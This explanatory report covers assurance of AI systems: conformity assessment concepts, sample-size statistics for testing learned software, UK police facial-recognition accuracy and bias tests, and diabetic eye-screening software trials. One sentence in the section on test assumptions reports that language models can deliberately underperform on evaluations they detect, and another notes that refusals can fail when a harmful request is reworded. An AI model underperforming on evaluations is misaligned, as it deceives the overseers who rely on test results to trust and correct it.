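# Assurance of language models and computer-vision systems in regulated and business-critical use

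## What assurance is and why learned systems are hard to certify

Assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that a system meets stated claims in a stated use. It is much older than computing. Accountants audit company books and laboratories test electrical plugs so that people who cannot examine these themselves have some grounds for relying on them. Regulators and customers now want the same kind of evidence for two kinds of software that learn from data: language models, which generate text after training on very large collections of it, and computer-vision systems, which classify or locate things in images. Police forces, eye clinics, car makers and banks use such software where a mistake can deprive someone of liberty, sight, life or savings.

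The British government defines AI assurance as work that "measures, evaluates and communicates the trustworthiness of AI systems", a definition quoted in *AI Assurance* (2025) by the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators. An audit is narrower and checks whether a firm complies with a law, an industry standard or its own policies. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the CDEI, a British government advisory body, takes its model of an assurance engagement from accountancy. In this model, one party is responsible for the subject, a practitioner examines it, and someone else relies on the result. The engagement also needs a subject that the practitioner can identify and evaluate consistently, criteria to judge it against, enough relevant evidence, and a conclusion. For learned software, the main difficulties are with the criteria and with the subject, which can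 change.

### A bicycle helmet and its checkers

Bicycle helmets illustrate the parts well because their requirements are short and complete. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) sets out the federal test in its *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance*. A tester conditions at least eight helmets of each size of a model for four to 24 hours: two at room temperature, two in a freezer at about −15 °C, two in an oven at about 50 °C and two under water. Within two minutes of taking a conditioned helmet out, the tester straps it to a dummy head containing an accelerometer and drops it onto an anvil. It hits a flat anvil at about 6.2 metres per second, or a hemispherical or kerb-shaped one at about 4.8. The model fails if peak acceleration exceeds 300 g (300 times the acceleration of gravity) for any helmet. In a separate test, a falling 4 kg weight jerks the fastened straps, which may not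 stretch by more than 30 mm.

The names for these activities come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the two international standards organisations. Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether something meets stated requirements, including the maker's own checks. Dropping the helmet is testing, because the tester determines a characteristic by a set procedure. Looking over a finished batch for cracked shells and missing warning labels is inspection, which can rely on professional judgement. An auditor examines records and other information, such as the test results that a US helmet maker must keep for at least three years and hand over within 48 hours of a request.

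Testing, inspection and audit only gather evidence. Someone then has to review it, decide whether the helmet meets the requirements, and, if it does, issue a formal statement saying so. The statement is called a declaration if the maker issues it and certification if an independent body does. Accreditation is a formal statement that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial.

The maker is the first party, even when it hires a consultant whose work it controls. The second party is the buyer, or anyone else with a user's interest in the product. For example, a bike-hire firm that buys a thousand helmets and drops a few to test them is doing second-party testing. ISO/IEC also put regulators that enforce consumer law in this group. A third party is independent of the maker and has no user interest in the product. Independence here means freedom from the maker's control, so laboratories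 and certifiers can be third parties even though the maker usually pays them.

How much outside checking a helmet needs depends on the law. In the United States, the maker of an adult helmet may run the tests itself and attach a label certifying compliance. American law calls this certification, but the ISO/IEC term is declaration. For children's products, including helmets, a federal rule described in CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance* requires testing by a third-party laboratory, and the commission has accepted more than 600 laboratories to do it. European law requires a certifier. BSI's *EU Type Examination Certificate* for a helmet by the British firm Hedkayse records that BSI examined the model against the European cycle-helmet standard, EN 1078. BSI acted as a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessment under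 EU law.

Outside checks take time and money. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) say that makers generally issue their own declaration of conformity when a bad product would do little harm, when penalties deter them from selling one, or when it can be taken off the market.

### Who checks the checkers

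A certificate is only as trustworthy as the body that issued it, so regulators want a reason to trust that body. Usually, the regulator sets the requirement and decides whose results it will accept. An accreditation body assesses laboratories and certifiers, which then assess the product, and the maker sells it with the resulting statement attached. CPSC's *Third-Party Testing Laboratory Accreditation & Small Entity Compliance Guide* describes how this works for children's products in the United States. The tests must be done by an accredited laboratory that the commission has accepted for those specific tests, and the maker then issues the children's product certificate. Each EU member state has a single national accreditation body, which derives its authority from the state under the regulation on EUR-Lex (2021) and must operate on a not-for-profit basis, as European Accreditation notes.

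Each link in the chain has its own standard: ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories, 17065 for bodies that certify products, and 17011 for accreditation bodies. Carnahan and Phelps point out that accreditation bodies, at the top of the chain, attest to their own compliance with 17011, which makes the top link a first-party declaration. Peer evaluation by assessors from other accreditation bodies supports that declaration. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation replaced two older international associations, one for laboratories and one for certifiers. It says that confidence in the worldwide system still rests on peer evaluation (Global Accreditation Cooperation, 2026).

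Accreditation covers named activities, so a laboratory may be accredited to drop-test helmets and nothing else. An accreditor can only judge how competently a laboratory carries out a written method, and for many uses of learned software, nobody has agreed on a method yet.

The chain also has to hold over time. Surveillance means repeating the checks so that a certificate stays valid, and the body that issued the certificate can suspend or withdraw it. For example, the US regulator of radio equipment requires its certifiers to obtain samples from suppliers or the market, retest them and report every year.

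### Management, process and product

Certificates cover different things, and buyers easily confuse them. Some cover an organisation's management. An auditor checks that the firm has policies, for example on quality or information security, and follows them. ISO 9001 is a familiar standard of this type for quality, and newer ones deal with AI. Other certificates cover the process a team used to develop a particular product. Aviation and medical regulators rely on process standards for software, such as DO-178C for aircraft and IEC 62304 for medical devices, which set out how a team must plan, review and test its code. A third kind covers a product's performance and rests on measurements of the product itself, such as the helmet's 300 g.

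A firm with a valid quality certificate can still sell a helmet that fails an impact test with a reading of 310 g. But good readings from eight helmets give little reason to trust the next ten thousand unless the factory makes them all alike. Evidence about management and process helps show whether it does.

Even a product certificate shows only that the product meets the certificate's criteria. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot safety standard that covers only the cord, although the heating element also matters. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools is an example of the same mistake. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* concludes that the law's scope was apparently too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do.

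### Why learning from data strains the arrangement

The helmet test needs only eight samples for two reasons, both of which are weaker for learned software. First, the document contains everything a tester needs to decide whether a helmet passes. Second, engineers understand foam and plastic well enough to infer how a helmet will perform in untested conditions. For example, a helmet that passes at −15 °C and at room temperature will almost certainly pass at 5 °C.

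Nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like. A developer who wants a pedestrian detector therefore collects pictures, marks the pedestrians in them, and runs a training procedure that adjusts millions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the outputs match the marks. The pictures replace the specification. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes the resulting behaviour as emerging from the interaction of the parameters rather than from explicit rules.

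Requirements for learned systems are mostly general statements of intent. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this a specification bottleneck. Safety requirements for learned systems that act in the physical world are rarely complete enough to provide a property to prove formally or criteria for a conformance test.

The conflict is clearest in the security certification of IT products. Under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, a claim is a list of items, such as specific encryption suites and key sizes, and the laboratory checks each one. *SoK* (2026), a study of how these evaluations fail, argues that a learned component breaks this method at every step, because its behaviour is a function that no one can list, its version changes whenever its weights do, and its typical failures have to be discovered. *SoK* leaves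 open what a security requirement for a classifier should assert.

Reading a learned system's code reveals little about how it will behave. In an ordinary program that treats customers under 18 differently, a tester can find the comparison with 18 and try 17, 18 and 19. The code of a neural network, the type of program behind current language models and most vision systems, is generic arithmetic that looks much the same whatever the network has learned. The weights determine where the network starts to treat inputs differently, and these boundaries can fall in unexpected places. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to change the output, among the faults specific to machine learning. Similarly, a language model that refuses a harmful request may comply when the same request comes in another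 form. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites earlier experiments on this weakness. Learned systems are hard to certify because they generalise beyond their training data, but no one can state in advance where that generalisation stops.

One response is to replace impossible claims about every input with checkable claims about how often a system behaves acceptably. *Lumos* (2025), a method for certifying systems built on language models, tests claims such as that a response is safe with probability at least 0.99 over a given distribution of prompts that tend to elicit harm. The tester draws prompts at random from the distribution, counts the acceptable responses and computes a confidence interval. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a similar certificate for regulators, stating that the probability of failure over a stated domain does not exceed a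 fixed figure. The certificate does not apply outside that domain, so the system needs a separate monitor to detect when it has left. Certificates of this kind cover only the chosen distribution and a fixed version of the system.

### Four kinds of change

Apart from wear, a certified helmet stays as it was when the laboratory drop-tested it, but a learned system can come to differ in four ways from what the tester saw. Each calls for a different response.

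A system's inputs may change while its software stays the same. For example, a hospital buys a new camera, winter comes, or customers start writing in another language. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Version control will not reveal it, so someone has to monitor the inputs or the results.

The maker may also update the model by retraining it on new data or adjusting it after complaints. A reviewer can read the lines changed by an ordinary software patch, but retraining can change every weight at once. A model that improves on average may get worse on inputs that the previous version handled well. The maker at least knows when the model changed and can repeat the tests before release.

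That reassurance is lost when a supplier makes the change. Many applications consist of a modest amount of code around a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company often trains and runs on its own servers. When the supplier replaces the model, the application changes even if its maker has not touched the code, and yearly surveillance could miss several such replacements. A contract may fix the version, but only until the supplier retires it. The supplier's technical control does not relieve the deploying firm of its legal duties. DRCF notes that British consumer law applies to a firm that deploys a system, whether the firm built it or obtained it from someone else.

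Even a frozen language model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time, because it computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and usually picks among the candidates at random. A single pass through a test set is therefore misleading. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes an experiment with 90 prompts and 9,000 outputs per model, an average of 100 per prompt. It concludes that models with comparable scores on ordinary benchmarks may differ about tenfold in the number of failures to expect in service. Running each prompt many times addresses this problem but multiplies the work each test requires.

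### How many tests are enough

If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a tester sees none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

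Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Allowing for a single failure in the last case raises the number of trials to about 47,000.

For eight helmets, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 31% on the share that are bad. People still trust approved helmets because most of the evidence for their safety comes from knowledge of the materials and the factory. Far less such knowledge is available for a learned system, so the evidence has to come mainly from the sample.

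Test samples are often small. Kaur examines AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts for testing whether language models produce harmful answers. A model that passes all 520 has shown a failure rate below about 0.6% on prompts of that kind, but it could still give more than 5,000 harmful answers over a million similar requests. Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that such tests are nearly worthless, and for common failures the arithmetic supports this. Passing all 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14, but it multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3.

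Testing alone is impractical for showing that a system meets the lowest failure-rate targets. Sifakis says safety-critical systems must have failure rates on the order of 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation. By the same rule, demonstrating such a rate would take about 300 million failure-free hours, or some 34,000 years for a single unit. Engineers in these fields also analyse the design, and may combine all the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

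The 3/n rule rests on three assumptions, each of which proves hard to meet in the cases from policing, medicine, transport and finance that follow. The first is that the test inputs represent real use. The bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled, so a test on 30,000 daylight photographs gives no bound on the failure rate at night. Volume does not make up for variety either, since 9,000 outputs from 90 prompts reveal little beyond those 90 prompts. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lists the size of the problem domain and the lack of a reliable criterion for when to stop testing among the main limits of traditional software testing here. Makers can narrow the task by stating an operational design domain, the conditions of place, weather, light, users and equipment in which they mean the system to work. This gives testers a defined set of conditions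 to sample, provided that users stay within them.

The tested system also has to be the deployed one, with the same weights, camera, settings, instructions and filters. Thirty thousand clean trials of one version do not automatically count as evidence for the next. Language models add a further complication. Kaur notes that they can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, so the deployed system can behave differently from the tested one even when every file is identical.

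The last assumption is that somebody can recognise a wrong output. Software testers call the source of right answers an oracle. For the helmet, the oracle is the accelerometer, and for a summary of a patient's notes it is a clinician, though two clinicians may disagree. The failure count also depends on how failure is defined. The repeated-prompt experiment used three definitions: harmful answers only; harmful answers plus answers that should have been refusals; and both of those plus gibberish. If the grader, whether a person or a model judge (a language model that grades another system's outputs), catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n, and 30,000 apparently clean trials support a claim of at most 1 failure in 5,000. Where no oracle exists, testers often use metamorphic testing, which compares outputs with one another. For example, a detector that finds a pedestrian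 in a picture should find the same pedestrian in the mirror image. This method exposes inconsistency, but a detector that misses the pedestrian in both images still passes.

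## Police facial recognition tested by national laboratories

British police use facial recognition in three ways. In live recognition, a camera in a street or station compares passers-by with a watchlist of people officers want to find. In a retrospective search, an operator submits a picture, such as one from a shop's CCTV, and the software looks for similar faces among custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. In officer-initiated recognition, an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches on the spot. Every force in England and Wales uses retrospective searches, according to the official guide *Police use of facial recognition*. POST, the British parliament's science office, counted 13 of the 43 forces using live recognition in March 2026.

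### From a face to a match

The software finds a face in the image, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce more similar templates for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. The software compares two templates to calculate a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Each developer uses its own scale, so a threshold of 0.6 in one product is not equivalent to 0.6 in another.

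A phone with face unlock compares one face with one stored template. Police compare a face with every face on a list, and each comparison is another chance for a false match. If two different people match once in a million comparisons, a search of 10,000 faces will return a wrong person about once in 100 searches. A search of the 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database will return an average of about 19 wrong faces.

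Testers measure two error rates. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not on the list that return someone anyway. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people on the list that fail to return them. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. The figures below come from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), in which the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software that searches the Police National Database.

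| Threshold | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Even with a low false positive rate, most alerts can be wrong when few of the people scanned are wanted. Suppose a camera scans 10,000 passers-by, five of whom are on the watchlist. If the system finds 80% of those on the list and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, it gives about ten false alerts and four true ones, so fewer than a third of alerts identify the right person. On a day when nobody on the list walks past, every alert is false. The share of correct alerts depends on how many wanted people pass the camera, which no laboratory can measure.

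### Ranking the algorithms

Buyers often start with the ongoing vendor tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers send NIST sealed software, which it runs on its own computers against images the developers never see. Developers therefore can't tune their products to the test images, and they don't have to reveal how the products work. NIST publishes the error rates under the developers' names. Developers can submit new versions, so the ranking keeps changing.

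NIST began assessing differences between demographic groups in late 2019. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* traces this to *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini's research on bias in commercial face analysis. An average can hide very large differences between groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a seller of face-comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists finding that the top-performing system of March 2025 falsely matched women from West Africa older than 65 at 358 times the rate for men from Eastern Europe between 35 and 50.

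Each place in the ranking applies to only one version of an algorithm. Cognitec, which supplied the software for the Police National Database, released version 5.5 in 2020 and has since reached 5.9, with better results in NIST's tests. Biometric Update reported that the database was still running 5.5 when the British test was published in December 2025. The ranking also does not account for the buyer's cameras, watchlist or threshold.

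### Actors on Oxford Street

South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police knew from NIST's results that their algorithm was strong, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). They hired the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to find out how it worked on their own streets, with money from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

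Police cannot tell from an ordinary deployment how many wanted people the system misses, because nobody knows which of them walked past. NPL therefore put people of known identity into the crowd. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes 405 participants, who were either police cadets or people from acting and extras agencies. Over four days in London and one in Cardiff in July and August 2022, they each walked past police cameras about ten times and had a barcode scanned after every pass. NPL later replayed the video through the same software, NEC's NeoFace V4, using a list of about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers from Asian, Black and White men and women. Any match between a participant and one of these photographs was false. To measure recognition, NPL added the participants' own photographs to the list.

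The watchlist was about 20 times longer than any that police had used, so that the test would produce enough errors to study. As long as false positives are rare, their rate is roughly proportional to the length of the list, so NPL could scale the results down to shorter lists. At the default threshold of 0.60, the system recognised participants on 89% of passes. For a watchlist of 10,000, the estimated false positive rate was 0.017%, or about one passer-by in 6,000. Raising the threshold to 0.64 eliminated false positives in the test but cut recognition to 79%. An earlier version of NeoFace, tested with shorter lists, had a recognition rate of about 72% and a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

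Settings other than the threshold also affected accuracy. The 89% comes from a rerun in which NPL relaxed the rules for which faces the software should process. Under the original rules, the figure was 85%, with slightly fewer false positives. In Cardiff, where the temperature reached 33 °C, the cameras malfunctioned, and a hastily installed replacement recognised significantly fewer people until NPL adjusted the settings and ran the video again. Officers cannot repeat a live deployment in this way. Recognition also fell from 91% to 85% when more than 70 people a minute walked towards the camera.

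At a threshold of 0.56, the system falsely matched 22 Black, eight Asian and three White participants, although White participants made 45% of the passes. At 0.60, the seven people it falsely matched were all from ethnic minorities, four Asian and three Black. NPL found the first imbalance statistically significant but not the second, and concluded that the system was equitable at 0.60 and above, meaning that outcomes were broadly equal between groups. In Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*, an academic who had led an independent review objects that the study does not substantiate claims that the system is free of bias.

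The objection is a good one. If every participant were equally likely to be falsely matched, the chance that none of the seven was White would be 0.55⁷, or about 1.5%. This is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the comparison was chosen after the result was known, but the imbalance is in the same direction as the clearer one at 0.56. NPL's criteria add to the problem because they count a system as equitable if a difference between groups is not statistically significant, which is easier to achieve with a smaller test.

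NPL recommended thresholds of 0.60 or above. An official record, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, gives a threshold of 0.64 for cameras at Holyhead, with lists of 1,942 and 4,867 people. If NPL's test result holds at Holyhead, the system would give very few false alerts and miss about one listed person in five.

### Searching the Police National Database

The Police National Database has offered face searches since 2013, and police now make about 25,000 a month. The Home Office, which provides the system, commissioned an independent test in winter 2023, according to its *Summary* of the results (December 2025). NPL reused photographs of 401 participants from the 2022 study: custody-style portraits, phone and camera pictures, and selfies. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a reference set of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people who were not.

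With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Its weakness was that it returned lookalikes when the person was absent.

| Group | False positive rate at 0.80 | Share of listed people found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
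| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search with a Black woman's photograph returned a wrong person about one time in ten, compared with one time in 2,500 for White people of both sexes. The harm from such an error falls on the person wrongly returned from the database, who may become a suspect, rather than on the unknown person in the CCTV picture. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity. NPL estimated that if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong faces at the top of the list at a threshold of 0.70, though they account for about 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29% of the wrong faces, compared with 69% of arrests.

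The Home Office's *Summary* describes this more mildly, as a greater likelihood of wrongly including some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also reports that, at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches. In NPL's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of roughly 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

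### Who sets the threshold

NPL can recommend a threshold, but the police and the Home Office choose it. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A higher threshold would also produce fewer. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.85 cuts false positives from 13.1% to 0.2% and loses about two in every hundred correct matches. Investigators notice that the candidate lists are shorter, but they cannot easily tell that most of the missing candidates were wrong.

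The bodies meant to oversee police technology learned of the problem late. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that the technology had gone into operational use without adequate safeguards.

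The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia for a new national matching service and had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) test it on the same photographs. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports much better results. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the software found every listed person and returned no matches for people who weren't listed. Even at a lower threshold, where 5% of searches gave false positives, the only significant differences were between age groups. At a very high threshold, it found 90.2% of Black women and 97.4% of Asian people.

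A system with a perfect score on this test can still make errors in use. NPL identified the error-free range from the same searches for which it reports no errors, so new faces would probably produce some. About 3,900 searches produced no false positives, which suggests a rate below 0.08% by the 3/n rule. But several photographs of one person are not independent trials, because some people resemble an unusually large number of others. In the NeoFace study, one participant's pictures scored above 0.60 against five different people. Even if none of the 60 Black women in the test was prone to false matches, up to about 5% of Black women in general could be.

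The Home Office planned an operational test of the Idemia algorithm for early 2026. In March 2026, the National Physical Laboratory (2026) reported on a test of another product, Corsight's Apollo 4 for live recognition, again using the 2022 data. Reusing the data makes products comparable and avoids recruiting a new crowd, but every test then has the same gaps. For example, all five filming days were bright and sunny.

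### From the test to the street

The photographs in these tests were better than much of what police submit. If a picture was blurred or the participant's eyes were shut, the photographer generally took another. The reference photographs were taken within a day or two of the test photographs, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. Mansfield warned that poorer images might not give the same performance. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a joint review by Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate found a "sizeable portion" of police images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for forensic facial recognition. Almost 98% of searches produced no match or lead, according to the review itself, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*.

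List size matters more for the national database than for live recognition. Police watchlists are much shorter than NPL's test list, so the live results overstate the false positives police should expect from list size. The national database is about 100 times larger than the reference set NPL used to test it. The false positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 could therefore rise to about 20% if the rest of the database's photographs are similar to those NPL used.

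Counts from live deployments suggest that false alerts are rare. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police scanned almost half a million faces and reported one false alert, though Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation. London's rail police also had one false match in more than 500,000 faces, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). That trial cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. Neither count includes wanted people the cameras missed. The London results also may not hold for other forces, which may use different software or settings. Essex Police paused live recognition after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

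### How well human review works

In response to the bias findings, police say that the software never decides anything. According to the Home Office's *Summary*, a trained operator compares the submitted picture with the faces that the database returns and passes on any confirmed match. An investigating officer then checks each match again and must look for other evidence before acting. After the NPL test, police reissued their training and guidance as a reminder of these steps.

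NPL excluded human review from its tests, so it did not measure the effect of review. The reviewers' task is hard because the software has picked the most similar faces out of 19 million. Review also does little to reduce the imbalance between groups unless reviewers are better at spotting errors in the groups where errors are most common. If they reject 90% of wrong candidates from every group, a tenth as many people are wrongly suspected, but Black women remain just as over-represented among them. Reviewers cannot find the right person if the software did not return them.

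The best evidence on practice comes from an inspection that the Home Office requested after the test. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published the results in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's coverage, summarises the main findings. Some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence rather than evidence. Some made too few further enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026) reports that in August the data protection regulator had urged police forces that use facial recognition to improve their data governance and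 follow its recommendations.

The inspectors' findings show that human review sometimes fails, but not how often. Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to the inspection figures that CaraComp quotes. Counting how many possible matches were the wrong person, and how many of those errors reviewers caught, would require a record of each candidate, decision and outcome, but the inspectors found that police do not always log their searches. They also found no comprehensive law governing the technology. A week earlier, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had promised new legislation and an independent watchdog.

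## Diabetic eye screening software tested on patients its makers never saw

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness without early treatment. Health services therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes every year or two. Trained graders look for bulging vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and refer patients with enough damage to a specialist. England's screening programme produces more than 12 million images a year, and up to three people grade each one.

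Software can do the first round of grading. Screening programmes hold large archives of photographs that people have already graded, so testers can run the software on those photographs and compare its output with the human grades. They do not need to stage anything like the walks past police cameras.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. As in face recognition, changing the threshold raises one and lowers the other. Both also depend on what counts as disease. Graders rank retinopathy from mild to proliferative, the stage at which new vessels grow in the retina, and separately record damage to the macula, the centre of the retina. US veterans' hospitals refer patients with any retinopathy, whereas England refers those with moderate or worse retinopathy or a damaged macula. The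 same software can therefore have quite different sensitivity and specificity for "referable" disease in the two systems.

### The trial behind IDx-DR

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the evidence. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care practices in the first half of 2017. It excluded people who had already been diagnosed with serious retinopathy, who reported blurred vision, lasting vision loss or floaters, or who had had laser treatment, injections or surgery for the retina.

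Practice staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and then took two pictures of each eye. If the software rejected three attempts, they widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried again. Almost a quarter of patients needed the drops.

For the reference standard, certified photographers took stereo pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina as the pictures given to the software, and scanned the macula for swelling. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the stereo pictures by majority vote without seeing the software's output. This was a harder test than comparing the software with experts who see only the pictures it analyses. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test of that easier kind.

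IDx, the company Abràmoff led, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. One contractor managed the data. Another locked the software before the trial began and kept IDx from accessing the images and results until the trial ended.

The reading centre found more than mild retinopathy, or swelling of the macula, in 198 of the 819 patients in the final analysis. IDx-DR flagged 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The software flagged all 16 patients with proliferative disease, but a system that misses 17% of such patients would have a 5% chance of flagging all 16.

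IDx-DR passed the trial's formal test, which required sensitivity above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. Abràmoff and colleagues also describe it as exceeding endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The sensitivity estimate is above 85%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial does not rule out a true sensitivity below 85%.

The analysis omits 73 patients who completed the procedures: 40 without a full grade from the reading centre and 33 whose pictures the software rejected. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Nearly half of the omitted patients had cloudy lenses or lenses that could not be assessed, compared with a tenth of those analysed, and 47% were Black, compared with 28%. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the difference in race was not significant, but a chi-squared test on their counts,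 comparing Black participants with everyone else, gives a p-value of about 0.001. They found no effect of race on accuracy, but they could test this only in the patients they analysed.

IDx-DR performed differently when other researchers tested it on other patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024) reports a sensitivity of 95.9% but a specificity of only 68.5%. At that rate, the software would flag nearly one in three people without referable disease, compared with one in eleven in the trial. Makers still run their own trials for new products. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, a team that includes company staff, report three studies of the AEYE-DS system with more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026).

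### Seven algorithms on veterans' images

A buyer choosing between products needs results on the same patients. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) was an early large comparison of this kind, using 311,604 images of 23,724 US veterans, taken in Seattle and Atlanta from 2006 to 2018. Of the 23 companies invited, five took part, with seven algorithms, on condition that the researchers did not reveal which results were whose. Each company sent locked software on a workstation, which the researchers ran offline and erased afterwards, and the images stayed with the veterans' health service.

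The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84% when measured against the service's original grades. Experts then regraded a subset of 735 screening visits without seeing the earlier grades. On this subset, the human graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%, and only one algorithm was not significantly worse than them on either measure. Two others found more disease but gave more false alarms. The worst missed about a quarter of proliferative cases. All seven were in clinical use or had regulatory approval, but hospitals could not tell from the paper which one was the worst.

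The paper's main results compare the two cities rather than ethnic groups. About half of the Atlanta patients were African American, compared with 12% in Seattle, but staff in Atlanta also widened every patient's pupils and retook poor pictures. So the comparison cannot separate the effect of ethnicity from that of photography.

A flag was more often correct in Seattle (42% to 63%, depending on the algorithm) than in Atlanta (25% to 39%). Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to disease prevalence, which they give as 30% in Seattle and 15% in Atlanta. Their table shows that these figures include ungradable pictures, which the study counted as needing referral. Without them, the shares with retinopathy are 13.7% in Seattle and 12.3% in Atlanta, so most of the apparent difference in disease came from picture quality.

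### Eight named products in the English programme

These algorithms are now several versions old. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, published in 2025 by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, reports a much larger comparison, and this one names the products. The researchers invited 25 vendors whose software had, or might soon have, the European mark required for sale as a medical device, and eight took part. Google and Digital Diagnostics, which sells IDx-DR, were among the 17 that did not. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some may have feared poor results, so the eight products tested may be better than the market as a whole.

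The test covered every screening visit with images in north-east London in 2021 and 2022, more than 200,000 in all. A National Health Service (NHS) trust controlled the data. Vendors submitted their software to a secure server, and the researchers kept the human grades and patient details elsewhere. No vendor had trained on these images. The NHS and two charities, the Health Foundation and Wellcome, paid for the study.

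The table gives the share of visits that each product flagged, first among patients without referable disease and then among those with it.

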